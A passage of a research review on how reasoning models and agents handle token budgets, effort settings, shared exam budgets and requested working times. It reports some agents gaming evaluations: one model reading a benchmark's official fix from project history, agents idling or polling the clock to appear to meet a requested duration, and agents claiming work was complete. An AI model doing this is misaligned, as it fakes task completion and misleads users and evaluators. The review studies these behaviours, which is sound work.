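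The extra cost is much clearer. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at every effort level, the average cost at extra-high effort was three times that at low, although Hallie writes that Claude generally won't inflate its token use on simple tasks at high effort. The largest such increase across all the models and tests was 42-fold. Some of the money went on checking, as the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 at Sonnet 5's lowest level to 12.3 at its highest on tasks it passed at both.

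Switching reasoning off didn't always save money either. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every effort level, the run without reasoning took 21.5 model calls per task and cost over four times as much as the low-effort run, which took 5.4.

Higher effort can also change how an agent reaches an answer. In SWE-Bench Pro, a software-repair benchmark, the project history sometimes contained the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and on 75.0 percent at extra-high. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3 to 59.1 percent. Some of the benefit of high effort on the original benchmark evidently came from searching more thoroughly for the official fix.

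### Stopping or prolonging the reasoning by force

Budget forcing controls length without relying on the model to follow a limit. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied it to a 32-billion-parameter model that they had trained on 1,000 examples of reasoning. If the model reaches the limit while still reasoning, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, optionally followed by "Final Answer:". The model then answers from the reasoning it has produced so far, whereas an ordinary cap might have left no answer.

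The software can also make the model continue reasoning by replacing its end marker with the word "Wait". In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait" was added, it recounted and found three.

Muennighoff and colleagues raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50 to 57 percent by forcing longer reasoning, a gain of two problems on a 30-problem test. The benefit levelled off after six insertions of "Wait", and too many could send the model into repetitive loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that inserting "Wait" sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, because models switched back and forth between answers. It attributes most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning under budget forcing to the accuracy lost under short limits.

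Muennighoff and colleagues kept the model within every limit they set by forcing it to stop, while token limits in the prompt worked in only two of five test runs. They also tried limiting the number of reasoning steps, each meant to be about 100 tokens. The model wrote longer steps when it was allowed fewer, so the total number of tokens barely changed.

A method can control length perfectly and still produce poor answers. Aggarwal and Welleck compared L1 with the model they had built it from, using budget forcing to control the older model's length. L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher at 512 and 1,024 tokens. They attribute the gap to budget forcing often interrupting a calculation midway, whereas L1 had learned to plan a shorter one.

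Cutting off a model's reasoning can improve its results if the model tends to reason endlessly. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* compared limits stated in the prompt with limits enforced from outside, using seven open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model could write up to 32,000 tokens per programming task. For several model-benchmark pairs, more than half of the responses used all their tokens on reasoning and contained no program. In 94 percent of all such failures, the model was repeating itself in a loop.

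Asking for at most 8,000 reasoning tokens substantially reduced the share of responses over that limit for only one model, OLMo3-7B, from 36 to 22 percent, and it made another model worse. Instructions about how to reason sometimes worked better than a number. A prompt to briefly consider the inputs, outputs, edge cases and design choices reduced the share of responses over the limit from 21.4 to 3.6 percent for Qwen3-8B, with similar accuracy, but it lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by at least 17 percentage points.

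Forcing the model to stop reasoning and answer worked more reliably. CodeReason-7B's solve rate was almost 20 percentage points higher with a well-chosen limit than with unrestricted reasoning. Llama-R1-8B's token use fell from about 300,000 per correct answer to 61,000. These results use each model's best limit, chosen after the results were known, so a user who had to choose in advance would probably gain less. The best limit varied widely, and OpenReason-7B did best with no written reasoning.

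### When a training cap becomes a habit

Developers usually cap the length of responses during reinforcement learning to save money. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) found that the cap can still affect a model's behaviour after training. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on maths with a cap of 4,000 tokens and gave no reward to responses that hit it. The trained model's accuracy on AIME problems was 35 percentage points higher than the original model's when both were allowed 4,000 tokens, but 30 points lower when both were allowed 64,000. With 64,000 allowed, the trained model used about 5,000 tokens on average, compared with about 27,000 for the original.

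The trained model no longer tended to continue reasoning, and its accuracy on AIME at 64,000 tokens did not improve even when the researchers used "Wait" to prolong its reasoning up to four times.

Zavidnyi and colleagues also trained the original model to imitate its own correct solutions of under 4,000 tokens. When those solutions had ended naturally, the trained model did slightly better than the original with 64,000 tokens allowed, so short training examples alone did not cause the problem. When the researchers had cut longer reasoning at 4,000 tokens and forced an answer, accuracy fell by 38 points. An evaluator who gives a model with this problem a larger budget may see no improvement and conclude that the model can't solve the task, when the original model could have solved it.

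### Does the meaning matter, or the training?

Models do respond to the ordinary meaning of a budget to some extent. Verma's Qwen models reasoned somewhat longer when allowed more tokens, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that telling their model to think for longer could increase both its reasoning and its accuracy. But the meaning of a budget alone is not enough to make models follow a specific number closely.

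For close adherence to a budget, the consequences attached to a signal in training appear to matter more than what the signal means in English. BudgetThinker's markers were tokens the model had never seen, and the cap in Zavidnyi and colleagues' experiment worked without any statement in the prompt. Conversely, Lamb and colleagues' control model received clear budget information throughout its training but largely disregarded it, because spending had no effect on its reward.

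Understanding what a budget means helps a model apply its training to new cases. Lamb and colleagues' agents adjusted to unfamiliar budgets, probably because they could already tell that 20 steps is more than 15. A model that had only memorised a response to each training budget would have had no guide for a new number. L1 followed its budgets less closely on general knowledge questions, which shows that this ability carries over only partly when the task changes.

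It is less clear how far the training carries over to different wording. Aggarwal and Welleck trained and tested L1 with the same sentence, "Think for N tokens". Researchers could test whether these models learned to manage effort in general, or only to respond to one control, by asking L1 for "about a page of reasoning" or telling gpt-oss in an ordinary message not to think too hard.

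## One token budget shared across a whole exam

When several questions share one token budget, a model has to decide which questions to attempt, in what order, and when to give up on one. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested these decisions with mock exams and found that models mostly worked through the questions in the order given until the tokens ran out.

### How the exams worked

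Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 competition maths questions, and the prompt showed how many points each was worth. The prompt also stated the shared budget of reasoning tokens and told the model to maximise its total score. The model could take the questions in any order, skip some, or come back to them later. Its result was

score rate = points of the correctly answered questions / points of all questions

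The stated budget was also enforced. When the model reached it, the software stopped the reasoning and prompted the model for its answers in a separate turn, which did not count towards the budget.

Fan and colleagues tested seven models. Two were Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, and three were Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The other two, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, were larger and ran through DeepSeek's API. For each exam length, the researchers drew 50 sets of questions and reused them for every model while changing the order of the questions or their points.

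A model's reasoning on an exam is one continuous text, so the researchers split it at labels such as "Q3" and counted everything up to the next label as work on that question. A question counted as seriously attempted if it received at least 200 tokens or came up in at least two separate passages. Coverage is the share of questions seriously attempted.

### Early questions take most of the effort

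The table shows rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, averaged over all seven models. The coverage figures are for the five smaller open models.

| Measure | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens spent and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Order of solving and position in the exam | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Tokens spent and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
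| Tokens spent and points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Coverage | 80% | 61% | 40% |

Later questions received fewer tokens, and this effect was stronger on longer exams. The open models seriously attempted 4.0 questions out of 5 but only 8.1 out of 20. DeepSeek-V4 Flash attempted about as many questions on a 20-question exam (4.7) as on a 10-question exam (4.5).

The cap alone produces some of this pattern. A model that worked in order and spent exactly what each question needed could still run out of tokens before the last questions. The change from −0.17 to −0.48 is therefore weak evidence that models pace themselves worse on longer exams. The near-zero correlation with points is more informative, because the researchers assigned points at random in those exams, and a model trying to maximise its score had good reason to favour the valuable questions wherever they appeared.

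The method of splitting the text adds some error, since a model may mention Q7 while still thinking about Q3. The prompt may also have encouraged working in order, because it ended by telling the model to "think through each question carefully". But the pattern was even clearer on exams about short Python programs, where the correlation between solving order and position was 0.99 and coverage with 20 questions was 21 to 23 percent. The researchers set the budget for these exams at 3,000 tokens, about three times the number a correct answer typically used, to make them about as tight as the maths exams.

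### The exam as a knapsack problem

In a knapsack problem, someone has to choose which items to pack into a bag of limited capacity so that their total value is as high as possible. Here the bag is the token budget, the items are questions, their values are points, and their weights are the tokens needed to solve them. Suppose a model has 6,000 tokens for this exam:

| Question | Points | Tokens needed | Points per 1,000 tokens |
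|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 10 | 5,000 | 2 |
| Q2 | 8 | 2,000 | 4 |
| Q3 | 6 | 1,000 | 6 |
| Q4 | 9 | Can't solve it | 0 |
| Q5 | 5 | 2,000 | 2.5 |

A model that works through the questions in order solves Q1 and reaches the token cap halfway through Q2. It earns 10 of the 38 points, a score rate of 26 percent. A model that chooses questions by points per token solves Q3, Q2 and Q5, using 5,000 tokens and earning 19 points, or 50 percent. Q1 is worth the most points, but the model would earn more by using those tokens on other questions.

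A real model doesn't see the last two columns. To estimate them, Fan and colleagues had each model solve every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens, recorded how many it used, and gave a value of zero to any question it got wrong. They then compared the questions a model had seriously attempted in a 10-question exam with the same number of its highest-value questions. When points were random and the easiest questions came first, the overlap was 59 percent, the same as random selection would give. The overlap with the earliest questions was 76 percent. About a third of the reasoning tokens went to questions that the same model had got wrong when solving them separately.

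One attempt gives only a rough estimate of how many tokens a question takes, and a model can't know for certain beforehand which questions it will fail. These figures also don't show how many points the models lost by selecting questions poorly. To measure that, the researchers compared each exam score with the score the model got when it solved every question separately with an equal share of the budget. With 5 questions, models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average when they divided the budget themselves. With 10, the two methods were about even, and with 20, all seven models did worse on the shared budget, by 5.0 points on average. Some of that loss may come from having 20 questions in one prompt, since the model saw only one question at a time under the equal split.

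An equal split is a low standard, because it gives hopeless questions as many tokens as promising ones. In *R^3-Bench*, which uses sets of six problems, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) also found that an equal split beat the model's own division for three of six models when the budget was moderately tight.

### Planning instructions, new orders and new points

In one version of the prompt, Fan and colleagues told models that the questions differed in difficulty and that they should plan their token use wisely. This raised the open models' coverage on 20-question exams from 40 to 54 percent, while a hint that they could skip questions raised it from 40 to 45 percent. DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3-32B gained no coverage from the planning instruction.

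Planning spread the tokens over more questions without directing them to better ones. The open models still followed the exam's order closely, with a correlation of 0.60 compared with 0.64 without planning, and the link between tokens and points weakened.

The researchers also reordered the same questions and changed how many points each was worth. When the easy questions came first and were worth the most, answering in order was close to the best policy. When the hard, low-value questions came first, the two DeepSeek-V4 models still largely answered in order, and their score rates fell by 16 to 19 percentage points. Reasoning models also did worse with the hardest problems first in *REST* (2025), a stress test that puts several problems in one prompt.

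Most of the smaller models lost little or nothing from the same change, but points sometimes affected the order in which they solved the questions. With the hard questions first, Qwen3-32B's correlation between solving order and position was 0.55 when those questions were worth the most and −0.25 when they were worth the least, so in the second case it tended to work backwards through the exam. Three of the other four small models also departed further from the given order when the hard questions at the front were worth little. Fan and colleagues conclude that models adapt very little to changes in order and points, which describes the DeepSeek-V4 models well but understates how much some of the Qwen models adapted.

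### Satisficing or failure to plan?

Satisficing, or stopping once the work seems good enough, doesn't explain these results well, because a model that did this would often finish with tokens to spare. On the Python exams, 56 to 88 percent of 10-question runs hit the token cap, depending on the model, as did at least 96 percent of 20-question runs. The models also kept working on questions they couldn't solve, when lower standards would have saved tokens for the rest. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, similarly concludes that people and reasoning models both register that a problem is hard, but people give up and models carry on.

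Failure to plan is a better explanation, but the planning instruction shows that models aren't simply forgetting to plan. A model may misjudge how many tokens each question will take. It may also make a sensible plan and lose track of it, especially since it has no reliable count of the tokens it has used.

*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) provides evidence that models can ration a budget but fail to do so while working. A model sees 60 items of eight types, one after another, and may claim only three types. Claiming a type earns a point for that item and for every later item of the same type. Three types are common and five are rare, so it is better to wait until a type repeats before claiming it.

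The items are coloured balls in one version and maths problems in another, where the model claims a type by writing a script that solves it. In the ball game, Claude Opus 4.8 made 4 percent of its claims the first time it saw a type, compared with 99 percent when it had to write scripts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 24 and 100 percent. Both versions used the same sequence of types, so these models could follow the better policy of waiting but dropped it when claiming a type required writing a script.

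The exam results may not fully apply to stronger models, since five of the seven models tested were small and none came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Wang and Xu found a similar weakness in stronger models, but they limited the number of scripts instead of tokens, so their result doesn't show that those models would answer exam questions in order. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading coding agents also struggled in a programming contest where tokens, tests and time all drew on one pool of credits.

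### Scoring a plan made in advance

To separate planning from carrying out the plan, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, asked only for the plan. They first ran each model once on every problem, recording its cost and whether the answer was right. They then showed the model a pool of about 30 problems and a budget equal to half their total cost. The model returned an ordered list of the problems it would attempt, with a number of tokens for each. The researchers scored the list against the recorded runs:

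efficiency = (plan's score − random order's score) / (best possible score − random order's score)

If a random order earns 6 points and the best possible plan earns 10, a plan that earns 7 has an efficiency of 0.25. A plan that earns less than a random order has a negative efficiency.

The researchers tested 20 models on maths, science, programming and general expert knowledge, and ran half of the models both with and without extended reasoning. When each problem used as many tokens as it had in the recorded run, average efficiency was 0.10, so the choice and order of problems were only slightly better than random. When a problem earned its point only if the plan had allocated enough tokens to it, average efficiency fell to −0.60.

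The plans' main fault was giving problems too few tokens. In one set of plans, 80 percent of the chosen problems received fewer tokens than the model was recorded using on them, typically about a quarter as many. Dividing the budget equally among the same problems recovered 57 percent of the drop in score between the two scoring methods. Plans were also poor when the pool contained only problems the model had already solved, so failure to recognise impossible problems was not the only cause.

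The −0.60 figure makes the plans look worse than they were. It comes from comparing them with a random order, which didn't require setting a number of tokens for each problem, and the prompt asked for estimates without warning that a low one would lose the point. A model told to use fewer tokens might also find a shorter solution. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested this by giving three models their own estimates as budgets. The models stayed within them on only 37, 16 and 6 percent of problems, though all three got somewhat more answers right than in the recorded runs.

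### Training a model to divide its budget

In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to divide a token budget across the problems in an exam. Each exam had one easy, one medium and one hard maths problem, which the model had to answer in a fixed order. Before each problem, it had to either skip it or predict whether the solution would take under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more.

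The researchers first trained the model on correct solutions labelled with their actual length, and on problems it had repeatedly failed, which they marked as ones to skip. They then used reinforcement learning on whole exams with a cap of 1,024 tokens. The model earned a point for each correct answer whose length it had also predicted correctly.

When the harder problems came early and the whole exam had only 512 tokens, training raised the average score from 0.15 to 0.93 out of 3 and accuracy on the last problem from 2 to 43 percent. Prompting the untrained model to plan before solving lowered its score to 0.05, probably because the plan used up tokens.

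Some of the improvement came from better problem solving rather than better allocation. With 4,096 tokens, more than the untrained model could use, the trained model still scored about 1.13, compared with 0.64 for the untrained model. Reordering the same problems tests allocation more cleanly. At 512 tokens, putting the harder problems early instead of starting with the easiest lowered the untrained model's score by 73 percent and the trained model's by 14 percent.

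The improvement carried over to exams with four or five problems, but Zhao and colleagues did not let the model choose the order of the problems or return to one. Developers can also have separate software allocate the tokens. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) presents a method that gives no tokens to questions with a negative expected return, which leaves more for questions where extra reasoning is more likely to help. The gains were largest when tokens were scarce.

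## Asking agents to work for a set length of time

People often give an agent a length of time instead of a number of tokens, as when someone leaves for a meeting and asks it to keep improving a program for two hours. Most token budgets set a maximum, but a request like this sets a target, so an agent that finishes early has not followed it. Time is also harder to track than tokens, because agents spend much of it waiting for tools. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, write the total for a run as

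elapsed time = sum over all steps of (time generating text + time waiting for tools)

One short command can start a program that runs for an hour, so an agent's estimate of elapsed time could be far off even with an exact token count.

### The AgentTime experiment

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested requests to work for a set length of time on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, software engineering, slide editing and automated AI research. Each agent did each task three times from scratch, with a different requested duration each time. The durations usually increased by a factor of four, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes for a science question, so that an agent would have too little time in one run and too much in another. The longest requested duration was 60 hours.

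The researchers ended each prompt with an instruction that began "Please work on this task for a full {N} {unit}". In a second sentence, they told the agent to complete the task as well as it could over that period. They removed the benchmarks' own time limits and hid their cutoff, so the instruction was the only budget the agent saw. A timer outside the sandbox, the closed-off environment where the agent worked, ran from when the task arrived until the agent ended its session. Agents could look up the time but could not see or change this timer.

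Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ran in the company's Claude Code harness, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in its Codex harness. All three used their highest effort setting.

### How closely agents kept to the requested time

| Measure | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Ended too early | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Ended too late | 41% | 48% | 34% |
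| Typical factor by which runtime missed the request | 2.86 | 1.77 | 1.18 |
| Response slope, all tasks together | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Response slope within tasks | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Increase in runtime when the request was 16 times longer | 1.9-fold | 5.0-fold | 12.1-fold |

The typical factor treats overruns and early stops alike. An agent asked to work for one hour is off by a factor of 2 whether it works for half an hour or two hours.

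Fable ran over on 79 percent of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89 percent of the longest, where its median runtime was 30 percent of the requested time. Most of Astra's misses were small overruns on the shortest requests. A run with a 75-second request counted as on time only if it ended by 78.75 seconds, so one slow step could make it late.

The two slopes differ because Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave harder tasks longer requests, and mixing such tasks can produce a slope even if an agent ignores the instruction. Six of Fable's runs show how large this effect can be:

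| Task | Requested minutes | Fable's runtime in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Science question | 1.25, 5, 20 | 1.6, 0.59, 0.67 |
| Finance task in a terminal | 4, 15, 60 | 12.1, 15.7, 18.2 |

Slopes fitted within each task are a better measure of how the agents responded to the requested time than a single line fitted through all six runs. That line has a slope of about 0.44, which suggests a moderate response, but the slope is positive mainly because the finance task took longer and also had longer requests. On the science question, Fable worked for less time when the request was longer. On the finance task, a request 15 times as long increased its runtime by only half.

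Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need, then stopped, which is what satisficing would produce.

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that had a time budget but no instruction to use all of it. On a benchmark called AutoLab, 65.6 percent of runs ended because the agent stopped, at a median of 32 percent of the budget. In their final messages, 86.7 percent of these agents claimed that the work was complete and 3.4 percent mentioned time. Agents checked the clock in only about a tenth of all runs.

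### Model or harness?

Fable and Astra ran in different harnesses, so the gap between them could have come from the harnesses instead of the models. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko therefore ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 18 questions and 16 agent tasks, with requested working times of up to 80 minutes.

| Model and harness | On time | Within-task slope |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 5% | 0.07 |
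| Fable 5.1 in Codex | 1% | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 61% | 0.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code | 27% | 0.78 |

Changing the harness changed each model's slope by about 0.15, while the two models' slopes differed by about 0.7 in both harnesses. The on-time rate is less reliable here. Astra's rate more than halved in Claude Code, but those runs also used a different provider. When the researchers repeated 20 of Astra's Codex runs through that provider, the number on time fell from 12 to 7. A small delay at each step can push many runs outside a 5 percent band while hardly changing the slope.

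Transcripts from both harnesses show one way Fable lost track of time when asked to work briefly. It did most of its thinking before first checking the clock, then counted the requested time from that check. Asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, Fable thought for ten minutes, checked the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes.

The difference between the models is large enough to trust, but the experiment covers only three models from two companies. Each agent ran each task once per requested duration, so a surprising result on a single task may be chance. Repeats would have been expensive, as the whole project cost about $93,000 in model access and hardware. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also tested only one wording, and "a full 20 minutes" may produce different behaviour from "up to 20 minutes" or "take your time". Running the agents at maximum effort may have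 made short durations harder to meet by encouraging them to think for a long time before first checking the clock.

*OWE-Bench* (November 2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, adds evidence on two other models. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same task and tools with different time limits. Opus noted its deadline early and paced its work to fit. None of its runs reached the limit, so the limit can have affected Opus only through the prompt. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 worked for the same number of hours on an aircraft design whether its stated limit was eight hours or sixteen, and its score was the same. Some models from outside OpenAI can therefore respond to a stated time, though a recent model may still lack this ability.

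### Time spent and work done

An agent can end on time without working for the whole period. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read transcripts of on-time runs, leaving out the question sets. They counted an agent as still working if its result changed in the last fifth of the run or if a program it needed was running then.

All four of Fable's on-time runs met this standard, but only 11 of Astra's 49 did. In 24 others, Astra rechecked earlier work, and in the remaining 14 it appeared to finish and then ran a command that only waited. Sol waited in this way in 3 of its 13 on-time runs. In a larger set of 158 Astra transcripts, which included the science questions, 9 percent contained such waiting and 47 percent ended in rechecking.

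These samples are small, and most of the non-question runs came from three benchmarks. Rechecking can also be useful, since it may find an error even if it usually finds none. But an agent that waits is clearly meeting the literal request without doing more work. Fable sometimes padded its runs too. When asked to spend 75 seconds on one science question, it had an answer after about 20 seconds, then kept calling the clock until the time had passed.

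Other kinds of budget can also produce activity without progress. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents that learned they had 16 actions instead of 8 used them to query a source that kept failing, and succeeded no more often.

### When more time improved the result

Each agent scored the same at the longest requested time as at the shortest on 62 to 64 percent of tasks, and higher on only 23 to 25 percent. Astra ran about 12 times longer at the longest requested time, but its score rose on 23 percent of tasks and fell on about 13 percent. With one run per request, some of the gains and losses are presumably luck, so asking for more time may help Astra on fewer than 23 percent of tasks.

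The tasks limited how much extra time could help. Astra already scored 96 percent on the science questions and only 3 percent on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, and extra time helps little when a task is either easy or far out of reach. Many benchmarks also score answers only as right or wrong, which hides partial progress.

On some tasks, stopping early lowered the score. In one task from OSWorld, a benchmark of work on a computer desktop, Fable scored 36 percent when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100 percent when asked to work for 60 minutes. The longer request evidently led it to finish work it could do but had left undone.

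Fable also responded much more strongly on open-ended work, where an agent can always optimise or build more. Its within-task slope was 0.77 on five benchmarks of this kind and 0.16 on the other thirteen. On an optimisation problem from ALE-Bench, requests for 10, 40 and 150 minutes produced runs of 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes. Fable used between 30 and 41 percent of the requested time, so its runs fell far short of the target but lengthened roughly in proportion to the request.

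*OWE-Bench* compared one long run with several shorter attempts that took the same total time, using the agents' own test scores to pick the best attempt. The long run scored 13 points higher on model training and 7 to 8 points higher on building and aircraft designs. The two approaches tied on page layout and on filling gaps in data. Longer runs also carry a risk, since some agents kept working on an aircraft past their best design and submitted a worse one.

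*Long-Horizon Scaling* compared an agent's last submission before stopping with its earlier ones. On AutoLab, the last submission was a new best 26 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for earlier submissions in the same runs. The agents' decision to stop depended on having submitted something, and their scores did not predict it. An evaluator therefore can't tell from an agent's decision to stop whether more time would help.

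### Estimating time before and after a task

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents to forecast how long they would take on each task, then measured their runtimes on the same tasks in separate runs with no requested duration. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes, but the median runtimes were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, although it followed requested durations to within a factor of 1.18. An agent can meet a requested duration by watching the clock and stopping on time, without knowing how long the task needs.

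Older models made larger errors on shorter tasks. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked four models to predict how many seconds they would take on 68 tasks, most of them simple requests for code or text. GPT-5's median forecast was about six times too long, and GPT-4o's was almost four times too long. The forecasts of two small open models were not significantly related to the time they took.

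Garikaparthi then chose 11 pairs of tasks in which the one that looked harder took less time, and asked which would take longer. GPT-5 was right on two pairs, far fewer than expected from guessing. It seems to have judged duration by apparent difficulty, though 11 pairs chosen this way are a small test.

Estimating how long a task took should be easier than predicting how long it will take, but accuracy depends heavily on what the agent can see. When Garikaparthi gave models no timing information, GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds for agent tasks that had run for ten minutes. Agents in a normal harness do better because their transcripts contain file dates, program timings and similar clues. With these clues, Sol's estimates of its own runtime on 23 AgentTime tasks were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the clues, Sol's factor rose to 5.38, and Fable's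 and Astra's rose to about 2.6. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short science questions. Without those questions, the factors were 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra, perhaps because a long transcript is itself a clue.

Models can use text length to estimate roughly how long a reply took to generate. Wang and colleagues, who distinguished clock time from token time, showed six open models two chatbot replies and asked which had taken longer. The models chose correctly in 67 to 92 percent of cases from the text alone, and in at least 93 percent when they also saw the token counts. In another version, timestamps showed that the longer reply had taken less time. The two small models still mostly chose the longer reply, while the two reasoning models followed the timestamps at least 94 percent of the time.

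### Deadlines in a negotiation

A deadline requires an agent to act before time runs out but leaves it free to finish sooner. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer, one as the manager and the other as the candidate. They had to agree on seven matters, including salary, holidays and starting date. Each copy had a private table of points, and some trades benefited both sides.

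The pair had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The software timed each message as if it were spoken at 150 words a minute. Both sides knew this rate and could see the whole conversation, so they could in principle estimate how much time had passed.

When OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest was told the deadline only once, at the start, 4 percent of negotiations (12 of 300) ended in agreement. When each turn also began with the number of seconds left, 32 percent (97 of 300) did. The offers were worth about the same in both conditions and the conversations were about equally long, but the models accepted offers far more often when they were told the time left, at 4.5 percent of turns instead of 0.6 percent.

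When the same model had a limit of five to nine turns instead of a time limit, it reached agreement in 98 to 100 percent of negotiations, so a lack of negotiating skill can't explain the failures. However, a turn limit is easier to follow because a long message uses no more of it than a short one.

Agents did not need to know the exact time either. In another version, each turn began with a reminder that the deadline was approaching and that the agent should act with urgency, but not how much time was left. This produced more agreements than the countdown did, most clearly at 360 seconds. The reminder includes an instruction on how to act, while a model given only a countdown has to work out how having 90 seconds left should affect its next move. But a reminder that appeared too early could rush an agent into a poor deal.

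In follow-up tests in May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues tried two other kinds of help. One repeated the original time limit at every turn. The other told the models to estimate the time used from the word count before each move. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in agreement:

| Added help | Model | Deadline stated once | With the added help | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
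| Original limit repeated | GPT-4.1 | 40.0 | 47.3 | 68.0 |
| Original limit repeated | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2.3 | 6.7 | 23.0 |
| Original limit repeated | GPT-5-mini | 19.0 | 16.3 | 28.0 |
| Told to estimate the time | GPT-4.1 | 43.3 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| Told to estimate the time | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| Told to estimate the time | GPT-5-mini | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

Repeating the limit helped much less than the countdown, so the models had not merely forgotten that a deadline existed. Telling the models to estimate the time helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest even more than the countdown did, which suggests that this model could track time but did not do so unprompted. The same instruction did nothing for GPT-5-mini. When the researchers removed the charge for speaking time, GPT-5-mini reached agreement in at least 95 percent of negotiations with the deadline stated once, but in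 only 21 to 60 percent when it also had to estimate the time. Estimating may have used up time, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

The countdown's benefit also varied across models and was statistically clear in five of ten configurations. Averaged over the three time limits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached agreement in at most 3.7 percent of negotiations, whatever its reasoning setting and with or without the countdown, so its results are weak evidence of how it handles time. Qwen3-8B reached agreement in about 31 percent of negotiations with or without a countdown when it did not reason first. With reasoning on, it wrote about 2,500 reasoning tokens per turn and usually ran out of time after two turns.

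In earlier experiments, urgency had a milder effect on answers to ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues added remarks such as "I'm in a big hurry right now" to prompts, and answers became 5 to 11 percent shorter on average across three sets of questions. Accuracy on the two easier sets stayed within about one point. The smaller effect is unsurprising because the remarks encouraged shorter answers without setting a limit, and the models had no offer to accept before time ran out.

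### Training a model to use its time

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to work within time limits on questions, text adventure games and small machine learning projects. They first had it imitate worked examples in which larger models solved problems under different time limits, checking a timer as they went. Then they used reinforcement learning with a reward that depended on the time limit T and the time taken t:

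| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Late | 0 |
| On time but wrong | f |
| On time and correct | f + r + λ × sin(π/2 × t/T) |

Here f is a fixed reward for finishing on time in the right format, r is the reward for accuracy, and λ sets how much using the available time matters. The sine term is 0.38 when the model uses a quarter of its time, 0.71 when it uses half and 1 when it uses all of it. The curve flattens near the limit, so the model gains little by using the last of its time. During training, the researchers also multiplied the reported generation time by different factors to imitate faster and slower computers, which prevents a model from memorising how long its text takes.

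This reward gives a correct answer a higher score if it arrives later, even if the model did nothing useful in the meantime, so training could encourage the kind of waiting seen in Astra's runs. The trained model behaved more sensibly in one published transcript, where it had 5.31 seconds to find the height of a cylinder, checked the timer twice, and answered after 1.36 seconds.

The researchers tested the model with three-quarters of the time it had originally needed for each question. The table gives the percentage of answers that arrived on time:

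| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 30.0 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
| Imitation | 46.7 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
| Imitation, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.3 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
| Imitation, then the time-based reward | 53.3 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. On AIME, the time-based reward added 6.6 points, which is only two problems on a 30-problem test. Reinforcement learning without time limits undid much of what the model had learned there, which fits Lamb and colleagues' finding that agents largely ignore a budget when their use of it doesn't affect their reward. The fully trained model also reasoned longer when it had more time, while the original Qwen models barely changed how long they reasoned.

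Giving no reward for late answers makes sense where a late answer is useless, but an enforced deadline can discard the most valuable answers. In simulated laboratory decisions with a 2.1-second limit, *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) found that late reasoning answers would have been worth about five times as much as those that arrived on time.

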